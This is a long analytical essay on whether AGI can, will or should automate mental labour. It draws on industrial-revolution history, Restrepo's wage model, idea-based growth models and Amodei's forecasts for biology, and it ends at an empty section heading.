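In an 1822 letter, the English mathematician Charles Babbage described how the French government had produced seventeen volumes of mathematical tables. Gaspard de Prony, who directed the work, had five or six eminent mathematicians choose the formulas and seven or eight skilled calculators turn them into starting numbers. Sixty to eighty people, few of whom knew more than basic arithmetic, did the rest by adding and subtracting in a fixed order. According to Langlois's *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002), de Prony took the idea of dividing the work from Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations*.

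Simple arithmetic was enough because of the method of differences. Babbage demonstrated it with the formula x² + x + 41:

| x | Value | Increase from the previous value | Increase in the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | | |
| 1 | 43 | 2 | |
| 2 | 47 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 53 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 61 | 8 | 2 |

The last column is always 2, so a calculator can find the next value by adding 2 to 8 to get 10, then 10 to 61 to get 71, without multiplying or knowing the formula.

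Babbage had built a small engine that did these additions and produced about 33 digits a minute, roughly as fast as a person could copy them down. He argued that a full-sized engine would cut the number of people needed from ninety-six to twelve. A little of that saving came from the mathematicians' formulas already being published. Most of it came from replacing the people who added and subtracted, which was possible only because de Prony had already reduced their work to steps that required no judgement.

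In *Cybernetics*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1948) wrote that the first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm. An American labourer could not live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. Wiener expected the next revolution to devalue the brain, "at least in its simpler and more routine decisions". Skilled scientists and administrators might survive it, as skilled carpenters had survived the first, but the average person would have "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy". He did not know whether relieving people of disagreeable work would be good for them, but he was sure that it should not be judged by the money it saved. He took his concerns to American trade union leaders.

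Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, was more confident. He predicted that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do", a sentence that AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon* dates to 1965. Twenty years later, no machine came close. Simon's 1960 essay on automation, which Langlois discusses, was more accurate. He wrote that people had lost their advantage over machines as a source of power and in many repetitive tasks, but kept it in flexible problem-solving, in using their senses and hands, and in walking over rough ground to wherever a problem was.

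Sequoia Capital's *The Cognitive Revolution*, a recent statement of the analogy, claims that physical work went from 99% muscle to 99.9% machine over about two centuries, and that cognitive work will soon follow. It estimates that each kind of work accounts for about half of a $120 trillion world economy, which shows why the idea attracts investors. Sequoia, itself an investor, has a financial interest in businesses buying more AI.

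The 99.9% figure is a poor measure of how much human work machines have replaced. A labourer can sustain about 75 watts of mechanical power through a working day, while a small car's engine can deliver 75,000. Millions of cars therefore make muscle's share of mechanical power tiny, even if nobody gives up a manual job. Computers could likewise perform 99.9% of the world's calculations while people still did most of the paid thinking. Sequoia partly acknowledges this when it says machines' share will rise because they will compute far more, not because people will think less.

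### Can, will and should

Set out as an argument, the analogy goes roughly like this:

1. People pay for both manual and mental labour, and both consist of smaller tasks.
2. Machines took over many manual tasks once they could do them more cheaply than people.
3. Computers already do some mental tasks more cheaply than people, and they are getting better and cheaper.
4. Therefore machines can take over mental labour, they will, and they should.

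The last line contains three separate conclusions, and each needs a premise that the other lines do not supply:

| Conclusion | What it also needs |
|---|---|
| Machines can do mental labour | People can build machines for all of it, including the parts that nobody can reduce to routine |
| Machines will do it | The machines will cost less than the people they replace, and customers and governments will accept them |
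| Machines should do it | The gains outweigh the losses, including the losses of people whose work loses its value, and no better way exists to get them |

The industrial age gives some support to the conclusion that AGI is achievable in practice, because it shows that engineers can mechanise skills that once took years to learn, such as spinning and weaving. But it never produced a general-purpose machine for manual labour. A steam engine could drive a pump or a mill, but each job still needed its own machine. Computing power can also be applied to many tasks, and the builders hope that training can produce a single system that does them all. The history of manual labour has no example of that. It is better evidence that many narrow machines will do many mental tasks than that AGI will be built. The case for AGI has to rest on the evidence about learning, scale and performance.

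Whether a feasible machine gets built and used depends mainly on cost. Babbage never completed his full-sized engine, although his principles were sound. Even a cheap and capable machine may not be adopted until a law changes or customers trust it. Someone who says AGI is necessary, meaning sure to happen, is therefore making a claim about prices and politics as well as technology.

Arguing that thinking should be automated also requires judging that the result would be good, and Sequoia bases that judgement on how industrialisation turned out. The comparison helps only if automating thinking would affect workers in a similar way, and there are good reasons to doubt that it would.

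### A place to go

When engines replaced muscle, people still had to do the thinking. Sequoia notes that over 75% of American workers farmed in 1800 and about 1% do now. The farmers' descendants moved into other work, becoming radiologists, flight attendants and software engineers. Nearly all the new jobs used abilities that tractors lacked, such as judgment, speech, reading and careful handwork.

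By definition, AGI could do the mental part of those jobs and of any new job. The economist Anton Korinek makes this point in Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*, saying AGI could leave "few unique economic roles for human workers". New kinds of work would still appear, but employers could give that work to machines from the start.

Sequoia replies that machines have long exceeded people at uniquely human skills, such as making fire (the stove) and transmitting information (the internet). This doesn't answer the objection, because each of those machines took over a particular skill and left people free to use the others. Sequoia's better suggestion is that wanting things, choosing between them, answering for the choice and being trusted will stay human longest. That is plausible for treaties, which a person has to sign even if a machine drafts them, but it is harder to see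 how work of this kind could employ several billion people.

The experience of British textile workers shows how much the effects of automation depend on whether displaced workers can find other work. In the late eighteenth century, spinning machines displaced people who spun yarn at home, but they also made yarn cheap and plentiful, and many spinners became weavers. Later, a single power loom could produce as much cotton cloth as 10 to 20 weavers working at home, and factories needed relatively few people to tend the looms. According to Knowable Magazine, English handloom weavers in the cotton industry earned an average of 240 pence a week in 1806 and less than 100 in 1820, before adjusting for prices.

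In 1819 the economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later, he added a chapter to his main book conceding that machinery could make part of the population redundant and leave workers worse off.

### Leontief's horses

In 1982, the Nobel laureate economist Wassily Leontief wrote that machines that had displaced muscle were giving way to machines that take over the functions of the nervous system, in services as well as in factories (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss*, 2016). In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), he predicted that people's role in production would shrink, just as the role of horses in farming had shrunk until tractors replaced them all.

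The forecast has not come true so far. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* points out that American unemployment, which topped 10% in 1982, has generally stayed far below that level since, and that median real wages have not fallen as Leontief feared. But the history of horses shows that a long run of steady employment does not mean it will last. In 1910, after decades of radical technological change, horses were still indispensable for farming, transport and war. By 1960, their number in the United States had fallen by 85%. Horses had remained useful after the railways came because goods still had to be carried to and from stations, but trucks and tractors could do the rest of their work. The computers of the past forty years, like the railways, have left work for people to do, whereas AGI, like the truck, would be able to do the work that remains.

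Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, also warned that a rise in output per worker during automation does not prove that workers have become more valuable. He imagined a farm whose harvest stays constant as tractors replace horses. The harvest per horse rises every year, so by the usual measure the horses become more productive even as they become less worth keeping. Similarly, the number of calls per telephone operator is highest when only one operator remains, and becomes infinite when she too is replaced.

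He also saw limits to the comparison, since people, unlike horses, "can reason, and in our democratic society they can vote". Voting might give them a share of what the machines produce. Reasoning helped displaced workers in the past by letting them learn work that machines couldn't do, but AGI would take away that advantage. People can also own the machines, though many own very little.

### Moravec's paradox

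Much manual labour is still not automated. Builders, nurses, cleaners and fruit pickers use their hands in ways that are hard to reproduce in machines, even though machines have long been stronger than people. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was comparatively easy to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is now known as Moravec's paradox.

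Moravec attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing, grasping and keeping their balance for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined these abilities so thoroughly that people use them without noticing the effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, and feels difficult because people are not very good at it. How hard a task feels to a person is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. Learning from examples widens the gap between machines' abstract and physical abilities, because people have written down vast amounts of mathematics and law but little of their physical skill.

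Industrial robots have welded car bodies for decades, but they work in factories that engineers arrange around them, so that every part arrives in the expected place. Driverless taxis are more impressive because they cope with streets that nobody arranged for them. Sequoia says taxis run by the American company Waymo have 17 times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. But a car needs no hands and mostly has to avoid touching things, while a robot that changes a patient's sheets has to touch almost everything without hurting the patient. When OpenAI and others suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, their evidence came mainly from mathematics, software and games, as Moravec would have predicted.

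Langlois adds an economic explanation to the biological one. He argues that businesses usually redesign a job to suit a simple machine, because this is cheaper than building a machine as flexible as a person. Carpenters still assemble houses, for example, but a machine makes the plywood. For this reason, he expected machines to remain "idiots-savants" even if AI improved, while people crowded into work that calls for perception, movement, or judgement in ambiguous situations. His prediction still fits physical labour fairly well, but it now looks doubtful for mental labour, because companies have found it worthwhile to spend enormous sums on a single language model that can answer legal questions, write programs and prove theorems.

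Machines might take over much of mental labour while people still did most of the remaining manual labour, the reverse of what happened in the industrial age. Displaced accountants could then become electricians or carers. If a large share of office workers competed for such jobs, wages there would probably fall unless demand for the work grew just as fast. These jobs would also be safe only until robots improved, and if AGI is defined to include physical work, they would not be safe even at first.

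### What industrialisation did to wages

The economic historian Robert Allen gave the name "Engels' pause" to the decades when British output grew but wages barely did. Friedrich Engels had described the misery of English factory workers in 1845. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compares output per worker with the real wage, which is pay adjusted for the cost of living:

| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
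|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% (0.6% a year) | +12% (0.2% a year) |
| 1840–1900 | +90% (1.1% a year) | +123% (1.3% a year) |

Over the whole 120 years, wages nearly kept up with output. But the first period lasted longer than most people's working lives, so many workers never saw the improvement.

Allen thinks both periods had the same cause. New technology increased the demand for machines and buildings, which raised profits. Profits grew from about 20% of national income in the late eighteenth century to over 40% in the mid-nineteenth, while labour's share fell from about 60% to about 50%. Owners saved and invested part of their profits. After the middle of the century, investment had caught up with what the technology required, and wages began to grow as fast as output.

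Nicholas Crafts, whose earlier work supplied some of Allen's output figures, thinks the pause was milder. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020), he recalculates the growth in output per worker between 1780 and 1840 as 39%, and says that Allen's own cost-of-living index implies wage growth of 18%. These corrections reduce the growth of output per worker relative to wages from 30% to 18%. Other historians have estimated that wages rose by 35% or even 46.5% over the period. The higher figure would mean there was no pause, but Crafts sees no good reason to prefer their data.

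Crafts also disputes that employers gained at workers' expense. Dividing wages by the price of what workers buy measures their standard of living, while dividing by the price of what they make shows how much of the product they receive. Britain exported cotton goods whose price was falling fast, but workers had to spend much of their pay on food, so a week's wage might have bought a lot more cloth and only a little more bread. On the second measure, labour's share of national income rose slightly, from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860. Profits also grew as a share of income, but mostly at the expense of landowners.

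Machines may not have caused the pause. *When Did Growth Begin?* attributes it to rapid population growth, which pushed wages down. Crafts estimates that population growth on that scale would have reduced wages by about 25% in earlier times, so even a small increase was a good result. National averages are therefore weak evidence that machines held wages down. Handloom weavers' pay is much stronger evidence, because it collapsed just as a machine took over their trade.

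Sequoia accepts Allen's figures and concludes that the fear of machines was "short-term justified and long-term wrong". It adds that the change may be much faster this time, giving workers perhaps five years to adapt instead of the forty they had in the Industrial Revolution. Investment may also affect wages differently. In Allen's account, wages recovered because each new factory needed people to run it, so owners had to compete for labour as they invested. If the new machines can also run the factories, investment no longer raises the demand for workers in this way.

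### Restrepo's model

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what would happen to wages in that case. He is an economist at Yale and a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. He defines AGI as the knowledge of how to turn computation into any kind of useful work, including physical work that computers do by controlling machinery. The amount of any kind of work that gets done is

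X = L + Q/α

where L is the amount people do, Q is the computation that machines spend on it, and α is the computation needed to replace one unit of human work. Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work, and that the supply of computation keeps growing without limit.

He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Producing energy or food is bottleneck work, while crafts, hospitality and live performance might be supplementary. In the long run, machines do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work, because any that only people could do would hold back the rest of the economy and become so expensive that automating it would be profitable. People may continue to work alongside machines, or have some supplementary work to themselves.

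Wages then depend on what a worker saves:

wage = A × α

Here A is the value of what one more unit of computation can produce. If a worker does a job that would otherwise take α units, those units can produce output worth A × α elsewhere. No employer would pay the worker more than that, since a machine would be cheaper, and competition between employers keeps the wage from falling below it. People in supplementary work that has not been automated earn less than A × α, because otherwise automating their work would be profitable too.

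Suppose one unit of computation is an hour on a chip that performs 10^15 FLOP per second, and it produces $2 worth of output. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 FLOP per second for a human brain. If replacing an accountant takes 10^16, then each hour of her work is equivalent to 10 units of computation (α = 10), and she earns $20 an hour. If it takes 10^18, she earns $2,000 an hour. With Carlsmith's middle estimate of 10^15, she earns $2. Wages in the model therefore depend on how much computation a job requires, and without knowing that amount, we can't tell whether they would be high or low.

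Better software would also affect her wage. If programmers make machines ten times more efficient at accounting alone, α falls to 1 and her wage drops from $20 to about $2. If they make machines ten times more efficient at everything, α still falls to 1, but each unit of computation produces ten times as much, so A rises to $20 and her wage stays the same.

Growth does not raise her wage either. Take a world with a billion such workers, whose work is equivalent to 10^25 FLOP per second, and keep adding chips:

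| Computing capacity (FLOP per second) | Wages per hour, all workers | Output per hour | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | $20 billion | $40 billion | 50% |
| 10^26 | $20 billion | $220 billion | 9% |
| 10^27 | $20 billion | $2,020 billion | 1% |

Before AGI, machines and workers make each other more productive. In Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI, their contributions only add together, so more machines don't raise wages. Output can rise fiftyfold while every worker still earns $20 an hour.

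The world is far from the first row. Restrepo puts present capacity at about 10^21 FLOP per second. Even the 30 gigawatts of data centres that OpenAI has planned would supply only about 2 × 10^22 at peak speed, enough to imitate roughly two million brains at 10^16 each. Computation could therefore be scarce for years after the first AGI, and wages could stay high during that time. But these figures assume that a machine needs as much computation as a brain to do a job, and for a task like arithmetic it needs far less.

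Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If they were lower, a representative group of workers could move to a zone without AGI, produce as people did before, and earn the old wage. They would then produce more in the zone than outside it, which is impossible if the economy already uses everyone as productively as it can. The proof applies only to total wages, so some people could lose a great deal while others gained. It also requires that computation and human skill be the only scarce resources. If data centres outbid the people in the zone for land and energy, those people could not produce as they did before, and total wages could fall. Restrepo answers that the sum of wages and returns to land would still rise, but workers who own no land could still be worse off.

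### Comparative advantage

Economists who doubt that AI could make human labour worthless often appeal to comparative advantage, a principle Ricardo made famous. It says that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or draw 20 designs, and a person can write one report or draw one design. The machine could write five reports in the time it takes to draw a design, while the person could write only one. If she draws designs and trades each for three reports, she gets three times as many reports as she could write herself, and the machine's owner gets each design for three reports instead of five.

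This correctly shows that a person can still have something to sell when machines are better at everything, but it doesn't set a lower limit on what she earns. If anyone can rent another machine for $2 an hour, and it draws 20 designs in that time, each design costs 10 cents. She draws one an hour, so nobody will pay her more than 10 cents an hour, which is the result Restrepo's formula gives. Horses presumably still had a comparative advantage in something after 1910, but in most cases their work was worth less than the cost of their feed.

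Defenders of the principle can point out that people have long traded with others who are better at nearly everything, and that their wages rose as the world's population and trade grew. However, experts delegate work because their time is limited, and training another expert takes decades. A company can copy a trained AI system as soon as it has a chip to run it on, so this kind of shortage disappears much sooner.

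Another limit, according to Restrepo, is that when a small country trades with a large one, they do not both have to specialise. If people did all of some bottleneck job while machines did everything else, only the machines' output would keep growing. The price of the people's work would rise until it became profitable to have machines do that job as well. Computing power would be like the large country, and its cost would set the price of everything people sell.

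Some customers might pay extra for a human. Restrepo treats this as a higher α, since a machine would need more computation to make up for lacking a human touch. He asks whether anyone would refuse a sick child a far better diagnosis because a machine made it. Parents probably wouldn't, but they might still want a human nurse to explain the diagnosis, and people go to concerts even though recordings are often more accurate. A preference for people as such would set a minimum for some wages that no amount of computation could remove, and the model doesn't account for this.

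### Jobs so far

Computers have done some mental labour for decades, so their effects are the closest evidence available. The economist David Autor, quoted in Knowable Magazine, writes that they automated many middle-skill jobs in clerical work, administration and production. The real wages of Americans without a four-year college degree stagnated or fell from the 1980s on. Between 1981 and 2021, real household income rose 165% in the highest income group and 38% in the lowest. Foreign trade and other factors also changed in those decades, so these figures don't isolate the effect of computers, but they fit Wiener's expectation that routine mental work would lose its value first.

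There is still little evidence about how current AI affects employment. Sequoia claims that demand for software engineers, whom it considers the workers most exposed to AI, has been accelerating, but the firm is hardly neutral and its essay gives no figures. If it is right, demand for software has so far grown faster than AI has reduced the labour needed to write it. Total hiring can also rise while beginners find it harder to get a first job, because a company may want more experienced people to supervise AI systems and fewer trainees to do the work the systems now do. Jobs that depend on people correcting a machine's mistakes are also weak evidence about employment at a time when machines need no correction.

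### Who would get the gains

The argument that machines *should* take over mental labour rests on the enormous amount they might produce. Industrialisation made later generations much richer, and cheap mental labour might do the same, partly by automating research. But that later wealth did not compensate the handloom weavers whose work machines took over. Anyone who argues for repeating the process has to explain what the people who lose by it would receive.

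In the nineteenth century, most workers eventually gained from economic growth through their wages, because employers still needed them. Parliament also helped by giving industrial cities such as Manchester representation in 1832, restricting child labour in 1833 and, in the 1840s, repealing the tariffs that kept food expensive. If Restrepo is right about AGI, workers would no longer share in growth through wages, and nearly all income would go to whoever owned the computers. Workers' share of the gains would then depend mostly on political decisions.

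Leontief made a similar proposal for ordinary automation. He wanted to shorten the working week and have the government support family incomes, and he opposed slowing the technology down. The average week in American manufacturing had fallen from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, as workers took part of the benefit of new technology as leisure, but it was still 41.8 hours in 1977. Shorter hours share out the work that remains, however, so they would help less if there were little paid work left.

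Money might not replace everything that people get from work. Restrepo observes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but that in a world with AGI "we would not be missed". Sequoia is more optimistic, and notes that more people play chess now than ever, though machines have beaten the best human players since 1997. This is good evidence that people can enjoy an activity without being the best at it, but it is less reassuring for someone who gets satisfaction from being needed, such as the only doctor in a town.

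Restrepo mentions that the income could be shared through a universal payment or public ownership of computing power. Either policy could make most people better off with AGI than they are now, but building AGI would not bring either about. Without such a policy, the analogy gives workers less reason to want AGI than it gives the people who would own it.

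## The argument from science and economic growth

Builders also argue that humanity needs more thinking than people can supply. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind speaks of "solving intelligence" in order to "solve everything else", as the economist Carl Benedikt Frey quotes him in Arab News' *Will artificial general intelligence really be the ‘last invention’?*. In *Three Observations*, Sam Altman of OpenAI writes that faster scientific progress may be AGI's largest effect, and that we can now imagine a world "where we cure all diseases". At an Amazon conference in December 2026, Altman described a "new renaissance" and said OpenAI's next models would help discover new science, according to Business Standard (2026).

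The reasoning behind such statements is roughly this:

1. Curing diseases and making people richer both depend on new ideas.
2. Finding new ideas takes researchers, and each advance takes more of them than the last.
3. The number of human researchers can't keep growing, and may eventually shrink.
4. AGI could do the work of as many researchers as there are chips to run it on.
5. Therefore continued progress needs AGI.

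"Needs" here means that AGI is necessary for a goal, and the argument assumes that AGI is achievable in practice. Good evidence supports the second and third steps. The conclusion is less secure, because something other than a lack of thinking may be limiting progress, and AGI may not be the only way to get more thinking done.

### More researchers for each advance

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by how much each one contributes. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so each researcher now contributes less than an eighteenth as much, a halving about every eleven years. The paper finds the same pattern across other industries, products and firms,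 and the blog Nintil mentions a later study that applied the same method outside the United States and found a similar result. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews further evidence that points the same way.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings, a chip is about 33 million times as dense as it was in the early 1970s, so the next doubling adds 33 million times as much density as the first one did. It takes only 18 times as many researchers, so by this measure each researcher seems far more productive than before. The objection to the word is fair, but economic growth is also measured as a percentage, and keeping a percentage steady takes ever more researchers.

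Economists put this into an equation. In a simplified version of the one in Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*,

growth rate of A = α × N / A^β

- A is the stock of ideas, measured so that income per person rises in proportion to it.
- N is the number of people looking for ideas. Jones's simple model counts everyone.
- α is a constant.
- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Jones takes a value of about 3 from the case studies by Bloom and colleagues.

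With β at 3, doubling A means that it takes 2^3, or eight, times as many people to keep the same growth rate. Growth can stay steady only if N rises as fast as A^3, which gives

long-run growth rate = growth rate of N / β

If the number of researchers grows by 3% a year, income per person grows by 1%. Growth of 2%, roughly the American average for the past 150 years, would require the number of researchers to grow by 6% a year, doubling about every 12 years. Countries have partly managed this by turning a larger share of their people into researchers, but that share cannot keep rising indefinitely.

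Jones worked out what happens if the population shrinks. To keep a population constant, women must have slightly more than two children each on average. In the 2019 United Nations figures he uses, the rate was 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China, 1.4 in Japan, and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. Suppose that income per person is growing by 1% a year when the population starts to fall by 1% a year. With β at 3, income after t years is (1 + 3(1 − e^(−0.01t)))^(1/3) times its starting level:

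| Years | Population | Income per person | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00% |
| 50 | 61% | 1.30 | 0.28% |
| 100 | 37% | 1.43 | 0.13% |
| 200 | 14% | 1.53 | 0.04% |
| in the limit | 0% | 1.59 | 0% |

Income never rises as much as 60% above its starting level. In a more optimistic model, where ideas don't get harder to find, income levels off at 2.7 times the starting level. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet, because living standards stop rising as the population gradually disappears.

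The model supports the builders' third step, but it gives no reason to hurry, because income takes about 50 years to get halfway to its ceiling, and longer if the population falls more slowly. AGI also isn't the only remedy. Jones discusses policies that affect how many children people have, and countries could train many more people who have the talent for research but never get the chance. Those measures are slow, though, and countries would eventually run out of people to train.

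### Adding machine researchers

If AGI can do research as well as people, N in the equation becomes the number of people plus the number of machines. Suppose companies increase the number of machine researchers by 3% a year. Once the machines far outnumber the people, the shrinking population hardly matters, and income per person grows by 1% a year again. If the number of machines grows by 6% a year, income per person grows by 2%.

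If AGI made the number of researchers ten times as large overnight, growth would at first be ten times as fast. But the easier ideas would soon be gone, and growth would fall back to its old rate. People would end up 10^(1/3), or about 2.15, times as rich as they would otherwise have been. Growth would stay high only if the number of machines doing research kept rising.

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, show that growth could recover even if machines never did all of the research. Suppose the steps of a project are done one after another, and doubling the number of people on a step halves the time it takes. If AI takes over half of the steps and does them almost instantly, the researchers have half as many steps left and twice as many people for each. Their part of the project then takes a quarter of the time, as if there were four times as many researchers.

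By the same reasoning, if AI takes over 2% of the remaining human steps every year, the effective number of researchers rises by about 4% a year. If the population falls by 1% a year, the net rise is 3%, and dividing by β gives 1% annual growth in income per person. Machine capacity for research also has to grow by more than 3% a year, or the automated steps will become the bottleneck. Total output is flat in this example, because each person earns 1% more but there are 1% fewer people, so machines would have to keep getting cheaper for their capacity to grow that fast.

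In this example, people always do some of the steps themselves, so no machine can do everything a researcher does. Someone could therefore accept that growth needs machine researchers without accepting that it needs AGI.

Some builders hope for far more than a return to ordinary growth. Aghion and colleagues show that if machines did all the research, income could in theory become infinite at a finite date. Automated research could have this effect by itself only if β were less than 1, but Jones uses estimates of 2 and 3. The evidence that makes machine researchers look necessary is therefore also evidence against such an explosion, although one could still happen if machines also took over the production of goods.

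AI might make ideas easier to find because it could absorb existing knowledge much faster than human researchers, who have to spend more and more years mastering earlier discoveries. But AI would not replace the easy discoveries where those are already gone. Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing and write that AI may improve the fishermen, but "it would not change what is in the pond".

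### A century of biology in ten years

The most detailed forecast from a builder is *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. He predicts that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He expects this progress to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, eliminate most cancer, cure most mental illness and perhaps extend the human lifespan to 150 years.

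He dislikes the term AGI and writes instead about "powerful AI", which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, work on its own for weeks, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He also wants it to act as a biologist, with control of laboratory robots or human assistants, rather than only analyse data that others have collected. This is a higher standard than several definitions of AGI, which a machine could meet by doing the work of an average office employee.

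Amodei thinks that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He argues that cleverer researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often:

- A small number of people make most of them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck.
- Many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.
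- Many came from small projects that few people believed in, so money was apparently not the main constraint.
- Most do not depend on one another, so researchers can pursue many at once.

The first of these, which Lockwood calls "a powerfully compelling argument" in his notes on the essay, is weaker than it looks, because a scientist who has made one major discovery gets more money, better students and a larger laboratory for the next. The CRISPR example is stronger. The facts were available for decades before anyone connected them, and a machine that has read the whole literature might be good at making such connections.

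Amodei's specific predictions are less careful than his general argument. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, and thinks reductions of 95% or more are possible. At that pace, the death rate would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in a century. A 95% reduction would take almost 150 years, which is more progress than the compressed century he describes. He also notes that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century and suggests that it could double again. But, as he acknowledges, the earlier gain came mostly from preventing childhood deaths, and another doubling would require slowing ageing.

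### Waiting for cells and patients

Amodei predicts a tenfold speed-up rather than a hundredfold one because he thinks intelligence cannot solve everything at once. Cells take time to grow, experiments on animals take months, and studies of people take years. He also lists missing data, the complexity of living things, laws and physical limits as obstacles.

Even a tenfold speed-up is demanding, because Amdahl's law limits laboratories as it limits programmers. Imagine that developing a drug takes ten years, nine of which are work that AI can do ten times faster, while the remaining year consists of waiting for cells, animals and patients. The total falls to 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 years, so speeding up 90% of the process tenfold makes the whole only 5.3 times as fast. If the waiting takes five of the ten years, AI helps much less:

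| AI does its part | Overall speed-up with 1 year of waiting | Overall speed-up with 5 years of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 times faster | 9.2 | 1.98 |
| instantly | 10 | 2 |

Anthropic said that the drug maker Novo Nordisk had used Claude to cut the time for clinical study documents from more than ten weeks to ten minutes (Buntz, 2025, *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences*). That makes the step about 10,000 times faster, but developing a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years, and ten weeks is less than 2% of that.

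Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work. If a cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, it takes a large study to show that it is worth having. When a treatment works very well, the effect shows up quickly, as with the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which regulators approved in nine months. He therefore allows about a year per drug, close to the more favourable case in the table.

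This is plausible for an infection that people catch and recover from within weeks. It works less well for Alzheimer's disease or ageing, which develop over decades. Unless researchers have an early sign that reliably predicts the outcome, they have to wait to find out whether a preventive drug worked. Amodei recognises this, and thinks good measures of ageing may be the most important thing the field lacks. AI may well be able to find them, but the first check that they predict how long people live would take a long time.

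He has a better reply to the arithmetic, which covers how long one project takes, not how many can run at once. AI could start ten times as many drug projects. Each might still take several years, but after that delay ten times as many drugs would arrive every year. The limit would then be the number of laboratories, animals and volunteers, which cost money and can't be copied the way AI can.

Frey adds that a discovery helps nobody until someone can manufacture it on a large scale and get it approved. He also argues that much of the necessary knowledge is not written down. Foreign delegations travelled to Henry Ford's factories because they could not learn his methods from a blueprint, and Toyota's production system was hard to copy for the same reason. Privacy law and workers' reluctance would hinder attempts to record everything workers do so that machines could learn it.

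His examples are a good objection to I. J. Good's idea of a "last invention", but a weaker one to the more modest claim that AGI would speed up science. The visitors to Ford's factories learned a great deal by watching, and a machine with cameras and hands might too. Builders are also trying to automate the physical work. Anthropic has opened a biology laboratory near San Francisco, where it is testing whether AI can run robots with little human help, according to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*.

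### Weak links in the whole economy

The same reasoning applies to economic growth in general. The slowest essential tasks, which economists call weak links, hold back overall growth, as bottleneck work does in Restrepo's model. Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, observes that a desktop computer gives its owner 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but hasn't made anyone 100 million times as productive. Aghion and colleagues similarly compare computers, which have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, with power stations, whose efficiency has improved modestly and cannot exceed a thermodynamic limit.

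Sequoia Capital estimates that mental labour makes up about half of the world economy. Suppose AGI made mental labour free and unlimited while physical work stayed as it was. If the time for each step adds up, as in the research example, output would double. If everyone who now does mental work also moved into physical work and did it just as well, output would quadruple. A doubling equals 35 years of growth at 2%, but it would happen only once.

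In his essay, Altman assumes the opposite. He writes that a model's intelligence grows only with the logarithm of the resources spent on it, so each equal gain costs several times as much as the last. He thinks the gains are worth the expense because their social and economic value is "super-exponential", meaning that each equal gain is worth disproportionately more than the one before. He gives no evidence for this. If weak links limit growth, the value of extra intelligence eventually falls because the economy runs short of everything else.

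Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) summarises work by Jones and Christopher Tonetti, who estimate that automation produced about half of past economic growth. Their paper also simulates the future, and according to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), it suggests that AI will make output 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become noticeable some time after 2100. Over 14 years, a 4% gain is less than a third of a percentage point a year.

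Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that even in the fastest scenario Jones and Tonetti consider, growth rises to 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%. Output doubles in less than six years at 13% growth, and in less than three at 30%. He thinks machines will take over tasks sooner than Jones will consider, so much of the dispute is about how soon AI and robots can do the slow tasks. The weak-link model cannot settle that, because the speed of automation is one of its inputs.

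Jones accepts that automating intelligence could eventually accelerate growth. In the working-paper version, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he argues that the large gains will not come until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. He adds that serious harm may come sooner, because it can result from damage to a single link. Someone could use an AI that was superhuman only at programming to attack the financial system, long before any AI was good enough at everything else to make people much richer. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) concludes from Jones's reasoning that AI will add only modestly to growth for a decade or two.

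These are all forecasts. So far, companies and evaluators have measured productivity gains in particular kinds of work, such as Novo Nordisk's documents or the well-defined tasks in METR's assessment of Anthropic. Gains like these would be expected in the early years whether the optimists are right or the weak links limit growth indefinitely.

### The disputed enzyme discovery

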